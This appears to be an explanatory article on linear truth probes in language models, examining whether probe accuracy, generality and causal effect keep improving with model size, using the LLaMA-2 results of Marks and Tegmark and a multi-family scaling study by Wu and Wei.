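# Does truth encoding in language models keep improving with scale? Plateaus, reversals and ceiling effects

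## How is truth encoding measured, and what would count as a plateau?

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. They learn many facts in training, and when a model processes a sentence, its internal state often carries a signal of whether the sentence is true. Researchers call this truth encoding. They look for it with simple classifiers that read the internal state, partly because these might flag falsehoods that the model's output does not reveal, and partly to learn whether models encode truth in the same way across very different statements. Truth here means factuality, or whether a plain statement matches the world. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies "Paris is in Egypt", the statement still counts as false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) makes this distinction explicitly, and its experiments on three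 sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model are an early source for the claim that truth encoding improves with model size. Finding where the improvement stops takes more care than showing that it exists, because "improves" can refer to several measurements that need not agree.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it using the token itself and the tokens before it. The vector after a given layer is the activation at that layer and token position. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) probed seven sizes of model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. One activation holds 896 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. A ten-token sentence produces 240 activations in the smallest model,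 which has 24 layers, and 800 in the largest, which has 80.

A probe often uses the activation at just one token position and one layer. The position matters because each activation depends only on the text up to that point. In "The city of Paris is in France", the activation at "Paris" cannot encode whether the statement is true, because the country has not appeared yet. Marks and Tegmark use the activation at the full stop, while Wu and Wei's simplest probe uses the one at the last token of the whole prompt. The layer matters because activations in the first layers mostly reflect the words themselves, and whatever the model computes about the full statement appears in later layers. Researchers either fix a layer in advance or try several and keep the one that performs best on data set aside for that choice.

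### Training a linear probe

Researchers train a linear probe on statements labeled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Paris is in Japan" (false). These two statements form a minimal pair because they differ only in the words that decide the label. The researchers run the model on every statement, save the activation at the chosen layer and token, and fit a linear classifier, the probe, to the activations and their labels. This doesn't change the model. The probe learns a truth direction, which is a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate.

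Two ways of finding that direction dominate the literature. Logistic regression gives each activation *h* a probability of being true,

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where the weight vector *w* is the direction and *b* shifts the boundary. The fitting procedure searches for the *w* and *b* that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + c‖w‖²,

where *y* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The term with *c* penalises large weights. Without some such restraint the probe can go badly wrong, because with thousands of numbers per activation and only a few hundred statements, a flat boundary can usually separate any labelling at all, random ones included. For the same reason only the score on statements outside the training set counts as evidence.

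The mass-mean probe needs no search. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ₊, and of the false ones, μ₋, and uses the difference:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋, p(true) = σ(θ · h),

after the researcher has shifted all activations so that their overall average is zero. A corrected version replaces θ with Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, a record of how they vary for reasons other than truth. The correction turns the direction away from dimensions in which statements of the same class already differ a lot. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, treat the plain and the corrected versions as the two ends of one family, (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ. A very large λ gives back the mean difference, and a small one gives the full correction.

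A made-up example with only two numbers per activation shows how the methods differ. Changing a statement from false to true adds 2 to the first number, and changing the city from Kobe to Paris adds 4 to the first and 2 to the second.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Mass-mean score | Logistic regression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | true | (3, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| The city of Paris is in Japan | false | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
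| The city of Kobe is in Japan | true | (−1, −1) | −2 | 1 |
| The city of Kobe is in France | false | (−3, −1) | −6 | −1 |

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0), which is exactly how truth moves an activation here. It classifies poorly because the city changes the score more than the truth does. Logistic regression with a weak penalty finds the direction (1, −2), up to scale, along which the city has no effect and the classes separate perfectly. The covariance correction gives the same direction. But truth does not move activations along (1, −2). Marks and Tegmark point out this weakness of logistic regression, which becomes important when one tries to change the model's answers.

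### Accuracy, AUROC and probe error

Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe puts on the correct side of its boundary. With the boundary at zero, logistic regression gets all four of the statements above right and the mass-mean probe gets two, though a different boundary would have given it three. Accuracy therefore depends on both the quality of the direction and the placement of the boundary, and when a probe does worse on new data, the boundary is often the problem.

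AUROC avoids the problem because it depends only on how the probe ranks examples. It is the chance that the probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the example, the mass-mean scores rank the true statement higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A score well below 0.5 means that the probe separates the classes on these data but ranks them in the wrong order.

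Probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC, contains the same information as AUROC but makes improvements near the maximum score easier to see. A rise in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the probe error, and so does a rise from 0.98 to 0.99. On an AUROC plot, the second rise is a fifth the size of the first and easy to mistake for levelling off. An apparent plateau that can occur when scores are close to the maximum is called a ceiling effect.

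Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score should be compared with what a classifier could achieve from the wording of the statements, without a language model. If the wording reveals which statements are true, an AUROC of 0.95 may mostly reflect that wording rather than the model's encoding of truth.

### Linearity, generality and causal effect

Saying that a larger model has "better" truth encoding than a smaller one could mean that a linear boundary separates true from false statements more cleanly within one dataset. This property, linearity, is measured by AUROC or accuracy on held-out statements of the same kind as the training statements. If the score is low, the information may be missing from the activation, or it may be there in a form that no linear boundary can pick out.

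Generality is the degree to which one direction works across kinds of statement. Researchers measure it by transfer, a probe's performance on kinds of statement it was not trained on. Negation makes a good test. A probe trained on "The city of Paris is in France" and its false counterpart may have learned to detect truth, or only that Paris and France often occur together. Both kinds of probe would give the same answers on ordinary city statements but opposite answers on "The city of Paris is not in France", and on such negated statements a probe that detects association will rank false statements above true ones. A poor transfer score can also mean that the new statements are hard for that model under any probe, so transfer scores are best read beside the score of a probe trained directly on the new kind of statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions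 in LLMs*, found that generality varies with the layer, the type and difficulty of the task, and the instructions in the prompt.

Causal effect is about what the model does with the direction. The researcher shows the model a false statement, asks for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, and adds the truth direction to the activations while the model is running. If the model's answers depend on that direction, the verdict should move towards TRUE. Marks and Tegmark put this on a scale with the normalized indirect effect,

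NIE = (PD\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻),

where PD is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over true statements (PD⁺), over false statements (PD⁻), and over false statements after the push (PD\*). If true statements average 0.8, false ones −0.6, and the push lifts the false ones to 0.1, the effect is 0.7 / 1.4, or 0.5. Zero means that the push did nothing, and 1 means that the model now accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. A hard enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so careful studies add a control. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) is an example: its control directions, one random and one orthogonal to the learned direction, had almost no effect on the answers. Sadeghi and Becker instead compare directions at an equal disturbance to the model's predictions on unrelated text.

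The made-up example shows why a direction that classifies statements well can be poor at changing what the model treats as true. Adding the mass-mean direction (2, 0) to "The city of Paris is in Japan" turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), the activation of the true statement. Moving along the logistic regression direction until that probe gives the score of a true statement produces (1.4, 0.2), which matches none of the four statements, so the rest of the model may not treat it as true. Accuracy and causal effect also differ in real models. The probes that Marks and Tegmark compared had very similar accuracy on one dataset but very different causal effects on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed components that weighed heavily in a truth probe but little in the model's own output, and only about 6% of the model's answers changed.

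Linearity, generality and causal effect may not improve together as models grow. Linearity on city statements may already be near perfect in a small model, leaving little room for improvement, while generality is still rising. A larger model might also separate true from false statements more cleanly within every topic but along a different direction for each, which would raise linearity and lower generality. And if a larger model computes a statement's truth value at different token positions, intervening at the usual position could lose its causal effect even though the model has lost no information.

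### What "scale" refers to

Most studies use "scale" to mean the number of parameters, the values learned in training. This count is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so has both a total count and a smaller active count. Wu and Wei found that two such models had probe errors between those of ordinary models from the same family at the active and total sizes. Scale can also mean the amount of training data, which researchers can vary at a constant parameter count by comparing saved versions of one model from different points in its training. Or it can mean measured capability, such as the share of a dataset's facts that the model answers correctly when asked.

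The choice of models to compare affects the result. A recent small model may answer more questions than an older one several times its size, so a chart of many unrelated models against parameter count can show a flat or falling trend caused only by release dates. Comparing models within a family, meaning several sizes from one developer built by a similar recipe, removes much of this problem. It does not separate size from knowledge, since the larger models in a family usually have more facts available. Base models, which have had only pre-training, and post-trained models, which have had further training to follow instructions, also need separate curves.

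### What a plateau or a reversal has to show

A plateau is a range of model sizes over which a measure of truth encoding stops improving. A reversal occurs when a larger model scores worse than a smaller one on the same measure. Both depend on which measure and which statements are used. A reversal is different from an AUROC below 0.5. A drop from 0.95 in a smaller model to 0.85 in a larger one is a reversal, even though both probes work well.

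Two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend. When Wu and Wei fitted a curve to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, the results ranged from a slight worsening with size to an improvement more than twice as steep as the one across all seven models. The estimate stabilised only with about four sizes covering a tenfold range. A decline between two models can therefore meet the definition of a reversal and still be weak evidence about scale. A third size that continues the decline, or the same decline in a second model family, would be much stronger evidence.

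Comparing truth encoding across model sizes requires the same statements, training and test split, prompt format and rule for choosing the layer. A rule is safer than a fixed layer number, because layer 15 is more than halfway up a 24-layer model but less than a fifth of the way up an 80-layer one. The number of labelled examples used to train the probe also has to match, and ideally it is large enough that adding more no longer reduces the probe's error. The error that remains is the model's error floor. With fewer examples, a comparison between two models partly measures how quickly a probe learns on each.

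At 90% accuracy on the 354 statements in Marks and Tegmark's set of negated Spanish translations, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points if the statements were independent. It is probably larger, because statements built from one template are not fully independent. Scoring both models on the same statements and resampling the difference in their scores gives a more precise comparison. Retraining the probe on different random samples shows how much the probe itself varies.

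A plateau is harder to establish than an improvement, because failing to detect an improvement is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose probe error has been falling by a fifth with each doubling of model size and stands at 0.10 for a model with 7 billion parameters. The trend predicts 0.08 at 14 billion. A measurement of 0.10 with an interval from 0.07 to 0.13 is consistent with both a plateau and the old trend, while an interval from 0.095 to 0.105 would rule out the old trend. Sadeghi and Becker, comparing directions rather than model sizes, count every value within one standard error of the best as part of a plateau. Applied to model sizes, that rule would have the drawback of finding longer plateaus in noisier experiments.

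## What first suggested that larger models encode truth better?

The claim began with the 2024 revision of Marks and Tegmark's paper, in which they compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). They found that probes trained on one kind of statement worked better on other kinds in the larger models. The 2023 version held no evidence about scale because it covered LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B, which are the same size. Marks and Tegmark thought it unsurprising that larger models are better at telling true statements from false ones, but it was less obvious that a linear probe trained on, say, number comparisons would also generalize better to Spanish vocabulary.

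### The statements

Marks and Tegmark built their main datasets from templates. They wanted statements that were uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple enough that the models probably understood them.

| Kind of statement | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 1,496 | The city of Zagreb is in Japan (false) |
| Negated city locations | 1,496 | The city of Zagreb is not in Japan (true) |
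| Spanish translations | 354 | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor" (false) |
| Negated Spanish translations | 354 | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" (true) |
| Larger-than comparisons | 1,980 | Ninety-one is larger than fifty-four (true) |
| Smaller-than comparisons | 1,980 | Ninety-one is smaller than fifty-four (false) |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | 1,500 | It is the case both that … and that … |
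| Two city statements joined by "or" | 1,500 | It is the case either that … or that … |

They tried to remove cues other than truth. The cities all have more than 500,000 inhabitants and lie in widely recognised countries. They drew countries for the false statements in proportion to their frequency in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Each half of an "and" statement is true with probability 0.71, so about half of the full statements are true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, manually deleted words with several possible translations.

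They also tested the probes on harder material from other sources: 1,200 claims about companies, 4,450 miscellaneous claims that GPT-3 generated and people labelled, and 31,960 statements of factual recall. Some of these are ambiguous, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable," which is labelled true.

A final dataset, unrelated to truth, consists of 10,000 passages generated by LLaMA-13B. Half end in the model's most likely next token and half in its hundredth most likely. A probe trained on these passages learns to detect probable text, so its scores show how far probability alone could explain the results.

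### Number comparisons at three sizes

The three models differed most clearly on the number comparisons. The templates use the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten, and each dataset contains every ordered pair of them (45 × 44 = 1,980). Each ordered pair appears once with "larger" and once with "smaller", and exactly one of the two statements is true.

Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations with principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which the activations vary most. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features of their wording. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated cleanly within each dataset, but the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was roughly opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both datasets separated along one shared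 direction.

These plots show only the largest variation in the activations. A trained probe might find a usable truth direction in the 7B model that its plot doesn't show, if truth affected the activations less than the choice of number words did. The plots are better evidence for the change between 13B and 70B, because truth or something close to it is visible in both models, and they differ in how the directions relate to each other.

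### Features that change sign

Marks and Tegmark attribute the opposite directions at 13B to features that match truth in one dataset and falsehood in another. For example, the first number is larger than the second in every true larger-than statement and every false smaller-than statement. Similarly, a close association between a city and a country matches truth in "is in" statements and falsehood in "is not in" statements.

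A simplified calculation makes the explanation more precise. Suppose that the activation of a number comparison is

h = t·u + a·s·v,

where *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *s* is 1 if the first number is larger and −1 if it is smaller. The directions *u* and *v* are perpendicular and of length 1, and *a* is the strength of number order relative to truth. Among larger-than statements *s* equals *t*, so the difference between the class means is 2(u + a·v). Among smaller-than statements *s* equals −*t*, and the difference is 2(u − a·v). The cosine of the angle between these two directions is

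(1 − a²) / (1 + a²).

If number order is three times as strong as truth, the mass-mean directions for larger-than and smaller-than statements have a cosine of −0.8, and a probe trained on larger-than statements gets every smaller-than statement wrong. If the two are equally strong, the directions are perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark found roughly perpendicular directions for city statements and their negations in LLaMA-13B. If truth is three times as strong as number order, the cosine is 0.8 and the probe gets every smaller-than statement right.

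The truth direction *u* exists in all three cases, so a change in relative strength could produce the change from 13B to 70B even if both models have a truth direction. The calculation also shows how transfer accuracy can misrepresent gradual change. In this noiseless example, it jumps from 0 to 100% as *a* falls below 1, then stays at 100% as *a* falls further.

Training on both datasets together removes the problem because the number-order terms cancel, leaving 2u. In the experiments, training on statements and their opposites improved transfer. Adding negated city statements helped mainly with negated Spanish translations. Adding smaller-than statements to larger-than ones also helped, even though number comparisons look very different from the other datasets.

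A similar progression appeared across the layers of a single model, LLaMA-2-13B. In the early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction separating true from false negations of those statements. The two directions became perpendicular over the following layers and eventually aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like close association and later a more abstract feature that matches truth in both datasets. They think increasing model size has much the same effect, with small models representing surface features, medium-sized ones representing concepts such as association, and large ones possibly representing truth itself.

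In their 2023 version, they also considered whether the models might lack a truth direction and have only narrower features that happen to match truth in each dataset. They thought this unlikely, since one such feature would have to match truth across all the datasets and also influence the model's verdicts. It is harder to rule out separate truth features for comparisons, negations and plain statements. If those features overlapped more in larger models, transfer would improve in much the same way.

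Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, made the account of negation more definite by identifying two directions. Along one, true statements separate from false ones with or without a negation. Along the other, the separation flips when the statement contains a "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions and fails on negated statements. They found this structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-2-13B, so models far smaller than 70B can have a direction shared between affirmative and negated statements. These results don't contradict the plots for LLaMA-2-7B, a different model that Marks and Tegmark examined on number comparisons, but they suggest that parameter count is a poor guide to when a general truth direction appears. Bürger and colleagues could not rule out that their general direction is a combination of narrower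 features.

### Transfer between datasets

Marks and Tegmark's main test of generality was to train each probe on a random 80% of one dataset, or of a dataset and its opposite, and measure its accuracy on all the other datasets. They used logistic regression, mass-mean probes and contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction separating statements from their opposites without using truth labels.

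Average accuracy on the unseen datasets was higher in the larger models. At both 13B and 70B, probes trained on the two kinds of number comparison exceeded 95% accuracy on Spanish translations with all three probing methods. Mass-mean probes improved more with scale than the other two kinds, because they were worse at 7B and about equal in the larger models.

An average over datasets can also rise because of a change in just one of them. If nine test sets stay at 90% accuracy and a tenth goes from 10% to 90% because its direction is no longer reversed, the average rises by 8 percentage points. That would be a real gain in generality, but only from one kind of statement.

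The score on Spanish translations also needs some caution. In that dataset, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability as text, according to LLaMA-2-70B, is 0.95, so a probe that detected probable text would do well. The probes trained on likely and unlikely passages did do well there, but they scored below chance on datasets in which true statements tend to be less probable, such as the negated translations. Truth and text probability are almost uncorrelated in the number comparisons, so a probe trained on them is unlikely to learn to detect probable text. Its 95% on translations is therefore more convincing than the same score from a probe trained on city statements would be.

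The trend had an exception at 70B, where mass-mean probes trained on city statements and their negations transferred poorly, while those trained on the two kinds of number comparison transferred well. Marks and Tegmark list this as a question they could not answer. The result is hard to reconcile with the account of sign-changing features, under which adding the negations should remove the interfering feature and leave a cleaner truth direction.

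### Causal effect at 13B and 70B

The causal experiments covered only the two larger models. Marks and Tegmark gave each model two Spanish translations labeled FALSE and TRUE, followed by a third for it to judge. They then added a probe's direction to the activations at a small group of positions and layers. They scaled the direction so that adding it would change the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

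The normalized indirect effect is the fraction of the gap between the model's usual verdicts on false and true statements that a push closes. Pushing false statements towards TRUE gave the following values.

| Training data for the direction | Mass-mean, 13B | Mass-mean, 70B | Logistic regression, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
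| City locations and their negations | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Larger-than | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Larger-than and smaller-than | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

With directions from city statements, the effect fell from 0.77 in the smaller model to 0.58 in the larger one for mass-mean probes, but rose from 0.13 to 0.55 for logistic regression. Whether the larger model did better therefore depended on the probe, even with the same training statements. Averaged over the four truth datasets, the mass-mean effect barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.68, while the logistic regression effect rose from 0.20 to 0.58.

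One possible reason is that logistic regression tilts its direction away from features that interfere with truth. If the larger model has less interference, the tilt is smaller and the two methods find similar directions. That would fit the number comparisons, where the sign-changing feature seems to matter less at 70B. Much of the rise for logistic regression would then come from the probe finding a better direction, and the model's use of truth may have changed less.

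The fall for mass-mean probes is weak evidence of a decline in truth encoding. When the researchers pushed true statements towards FALSE instead, the mass-mean effect for city statements was almost the same in both models, 0.90 and 0.89, and the logistic regression effect rose from 0.19 to 0.99. The 70B model also differs from the smaller ones in where it gathers information about a whole translation statement, so the push may have missed some of that information. Finally, the effect is measured as a fraction of the usual gap between verdicts, which may differ between models. If the gap were 1.0 in a smaller model and 1.6 in a larger one, an effect of 0.77 would move the smaller model's verdict by 0.77, while an effect of 0.58 would move the larger model's by 0.93.

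The last row of the table is harder to dismiss, because a mass-mean direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels, had an effect of 0.68 at 70B. That was larger than the effect of three of the four mass-mean directions learned from true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the translation dataset, which supplied all the test statements. The directions differ more clearly when true statements are pushed towards FALSE. In that test, the effect of the likely-text direction dropped from 0.54 at 13B to 0.27 at 70B, while every mass-mean truth direction reached at least 0.89 at 70B.

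Adding opposite statements to the training data had mixed effects. At 13B, adding smaller-than statements cut the mass-mean effect from 0.71 to 0.26, although it made the probes more accurate on the same translations. If the added statements cancel the number-order feature, much of the original effect may have come from that feature or something related to it. At 70B the addition made almost no difference (0.67 and 0.66), which is consistent with the feature having become weak. The city results fit this explanation less well, because adding negated city statements raised the effect in both models. At 70B the effect reached 0.81, the highest value in that column, even though the mass-mean probe trained on the same data transferred poorly as a classifier.

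### How much three sizes can establish

If chance alone ordered the scores of three models, the scores would still rise at both steps one time in six. There is also no model between 13B and 70B, so a measure that stopped improving at 20B would look the same as one that improved all the way to 70B. The causal results cover only two sizes, so they can show only a difference between two models. In a comparison of earlier probe studies, Wu and Wei list this study as varying model size and probe type, but not model family, task or number of labels. Without results at several label counts, the study cannot show whether the probes on the 7B model were close to their error floor or would have caught up with more training data.

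Using easy statements makes differences in knowledge between the models smaller than they would be on obscure facts, which strengthens the case that the improvement is in how the models encode truth. But it also leaves little room for the largest model to do better. On 354 translations, an accuracy above 95% means at most 17 errors, so a probe that already scores this well at 13B can gain less than 5 points at 70B, whatever has changed inside the model. Marks and Tegmark add that they cannot use statements this simple to distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed, and that their findings may not hold outside the LLaMA-2 family.

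## How far does the improvement continue, and does it differ between model families?

The LLaMA-2 results cover three sizes of one family, so they can't show where the improvement ends or whether other families share it. Wu and Wei trained truth probes on 20 base models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using up to a million labelled statements per probe. Larger models had lower probe error in every family. In Qwen2.5, the only family that spans the whole range, the error was still falling at 72B. The rate of improvement varies a lot between families, but part of that variation may come from how developers trained the models, and some families have only two or three sizes to compare.

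### What the probe error measures

Wu and Wei built their truth dataset from Wikidata5M, a public collection of facts stored as a subject, a relation and an object. They chose 37 relations in which a subject nearly always has just one object, such as birthplace, spouse and political party, and wrote one sentence template for each. The true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", for example, is paired with a false one that replaces the army with the Marine Corps, which is the correct object for another subject. The dataset contains 1.15 million statements in minimal pairs like this one. The subjects range from famous to obscure, so a larger model may do better partly because it knows more of the facts.

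The training and test statements share no relations. For example, the test set includes statements about who is married to whom, but the training set has none. Probe error on this dataset therefore measures some generality as well as linearity. That generality is narrow because every statement is a short affirmative sentence. A model family could improve smoothly on this dataset and still fail on negated statements.

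Wu and Wei also used a probe they call CC++. Unlike the last-token probe, which reads a single layer, CC++ reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score in the text.

The figures below for the five families all come from this all-layer probe with a million labels. The results on training length, post-training and mixture-of-experts models come from the last-token probe, whose errors are not directly comparable with those of the all-layer probe.

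AUROC compares statements about different subjects, which may add to the error. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for individual components of a model's feed-forward layers that respond to correct answers in multiple-choice questions. On a dataset of two-choice questions about everyday physics, the best component was consistently more active (in some cases, less active) for the correct answer than for the wrong answer to the same question. But its overall activity varied so much between questions that the values for correct and wrong answers overlapped heavily. If trained probes behave similarly, probe error could be lower in a larger model just because the probe's scores vary less between subjects. Comparing the two statements within each minimal pair would separate this effect from a clearer truth signal. Liu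 and colleagues tested models from 2B to 13B, a range too narrow to provide much evidence about a plateau.

### Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B

Probe error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. Wu and Wei describe the fall with a power law,

E(N) = A · N^(−α),

where E is the probe error and N is the number of parameters in billions. A is the error that the law gives for a model with 1 billion parameters, and α sets how fast the error falls. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 2^(−α), whatever the starting size. For Qwen2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, with a standard error of 0.02, so each doubling multiplies the error by 0.86.

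For the largest model, which has 72.7 billion parameters, the law gives 0.147 / 72.7^0.216, or about 0.058, using the constants before rounding. This is close to the measured 0.056. All seven models lie within 0.012 of the curve.

Even this small scatter can hide the trend over a short range of model sizes. The curve reaches an error of 0.10 at about 6 billion parameters, but the 7B model stayed just above 0.10 with a million labels, as did the 3B model. The 14B model got below 0.10, but a study that stopped at 7B could have concluded that the family had plateaued just above it.

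Wu and Wei also fitted the law to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the error of the other four, across 11 combinations of probe and task, including tasks other than truth. For comparison, they used a rule that predicts the 3B model's error for every larger model, as if the error plateaued at 3B. The table gives the share of predictions within 0.02 of the measured error.

| Predicted model | Power law | Same error as the 3B model |
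|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

At 7B, assuming a plateau worked as well as assuming continued improvement, but by 72B the plateau assumption was right less than a fifth of the time. The power law was no more accurate for nearby models than for distant ones, which suggests the improvement didn't slow much over the range.

Under a power law, the error would approach zero as models grow. That can't happen if some labels are wrong or some facts never appear in the training text. Wu and Wei fitted two other formulas that add a constant for error that neither larger models nor more labels could remove. For truth, the fitted constant was zero in both.

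This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the seven errors at a million labels are also compatible with an error that levels off at a small constant. A pure power law and one that levels off at 0.02 can both pass through the measured errors at 0.5B and 72B. The two curves then differ by only about 0.004 at 7B, which is less than the scatter of the real models, and by only about 0.006 at a trillion parameters. The results rule out a long plateau below 72B, but they don't show whether the error eventually levels off at a few percent.

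### Slopes in five families

Wu and Wei fitted the same law to the other four families: Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma-4, Mistral's Ministral-3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3. The last column shows the effect of a doubling with the last-token probe, and the other results are for the all-layer probe.

| Family | Base models | α | Error after doubling | Error after tenfold increase | Error after doubling, last-token probe |
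|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 (0.8B to 9B) | 0.405 | × 0.76 | × 0.39 | × 0.72 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 (E2B to 31B) | 0.335 | × 0.79 | × 0.46 | × 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 (0.5B to 72B) | 0.216 | × 0.86 | × 0.61 | × 0.82 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 (7B and 32B) | 0.174 | × 0.89 | × 0.67 | × 0.82 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 (3B to 14B) | 0.104 | × 0.93 | × 0.79 | × 0.96 |

A tenfold increase in size would raise AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96 in a family with the Qwen3.5 slope, but only to 0.92 in one with the Ministral-3 slope. The three Ministral-3 models cover much less than a tenfold range, and their fitted AUROC rises only from about 0.907 to 0.919. This would look like a plateau on an ordinary plot, and one of the models lies 0.006 from the fitted curve, half the total improvement.

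Some of these slopes are much better supported than others. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, so a power law passes through both points exactly and its fit can't be tested. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to sets of three neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, which just includes the Ministral-3 value. The OLMo-3 value is also well within what a small set of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes can produce. The values for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are higher than those from any set of Qwen2.5 models covering a similar range of sizes.

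With the last-token probe, OLMo-3 has almost the same slope as Qwen2.5, so there's little reason to think it improves more slowly. Ministral-3's slope becomes even flatter. Its α of 0.055 is below that of every comparable Qwen2.5 run, and its error falls by only about 7% from the smallest model to the largest. This is the closest of the truth results to a plateau, but it rests on three models, and the largest is less than four times the size of the smallest.

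The Gemma-4 slope depends on how parameters are counted. Wu and Wei include the token embeddings, the table that turns each token into its first vector, which gives the smallest model, E2B, about 5 billion parameters, although its name suggests 2 billion. Counting it as 2 billion would spread the same fall in error over a 15-fold range of sizes instead of a sixfold range, and would lower the slope between the smallest and largest models to about 0.22, the same as for Qwen2.5.

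Families also differ in their error at a given size. At 8 billion parameters, the fitted curves give 0.057 for Qwen3.5, 0.094 for Qwen2.5 and 0.106 for OLMo-3. The Qwen2.5 curve doesn't reach 0.057 until nearly 80 billion parameters. A chart that mixed the two Qwen families could therefore show similar error for a 9B model and a 72B model, making it look as though an eightfold increase in size had no effect on error.

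Wu and Wei fitted the last-token probe to two other families. Alibaba's older Qwen1.5 models, from 0.5B to 4B, gave an α of 0.33, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H gave 0.42. The Nemotron-H fit uses only the 4B and 8B models, although Wu and Wei list a 47B model among those they probed. Including it would have tested the slope over a much wider range.

Small Llama models show a similar slope on a related task, detecting deception. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports AUROCs of 0.863, 0.908 and 0.936 at 1B, 3B and 8B when the probe is trained and tested on the same dataset. Probe error falls from 0.137 to 0.092 to 0.064, with a slope of about 0.37 at both steps, so the improvement is steady by this measure even though the AUROC gains shrink from 0.045 to 0.028.

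### Depth and width

Larger models usually have more layers and more numbers in each activation, so improvements that track parameter count may be due to one of these instead. Three pairs of models in Wu and Wei's study have the same number of layers but different sizes: the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, the 0.8B and 2B Qwen3.5 models, and the 4B and 9B Qwen3.5 models. Across all six tasks in the study, the larger model in each pair had about 30% lower error on average, which more layers can't explain. Their size laws, which don't include depth, give the same figure.

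Width is harder to separate from size. Wu and Wei used different measures of size to predict the truth error of models left out of the fit. Predictions were typically off by about 17% using width (the number of values in an activation), 21% using parameter count and 29% using the number of layers. Over all six tasks, width and parameter count did about equally well. The slope against parameters could therefore differ between families partly because developers widen their models at different rates.

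### Training length

OLMo-3 allows a more direct test of one explanation because its developer released saved versions from different points in pre-training. Wu and Wei used a million labels to train last-token probes on these versions.

| Point in training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 (10,000 steps at 7B, 15,000 at 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
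| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | not reported |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

Stage 1 is by far the longest part of pre-training, yet the training after it lowered the error by a further 26% in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. At the end of stage 2, the 7B model had almost the same error as the 32B model at the end of stage 1. Stage 2 lowered the 7B model's error about as much as nearly two doublings in size would have.

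Training can therefore change the apparent effect of size. The slope between the 7B and 32B OLMo-3 models is about 0.26 when both are measured at the end of stage 1, and 0.29 when both are measured at release. If the developer had released the 7B model after all its training but the 32B model straight after stage 1, their errors would have been 0.111 and 0.103, giving a slope of about 0.05. This is almost exactly the slope of Ministral-3 with the same probe.

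Training differences could explain the Ministral-3 slope if the smaller models received more training for their size or learned from a larger model's outputs. Wu and Wei tested neither possibility. The checkpoints show that training differences can be large enough to produce a near-plateau, but confirming that they did so in Ministral-3 would require checkpoints from those models too.

Differences between generations follow the same pattern. Qwen1.5-4B, from 2024, has an error of 0.14 with the last-token probe. The curve for Qwen3.5, released two years later, gives about 0.08 at that size. The data, the architecture and much else also changed between the two, so the improvement can't be attributed to training length alone.

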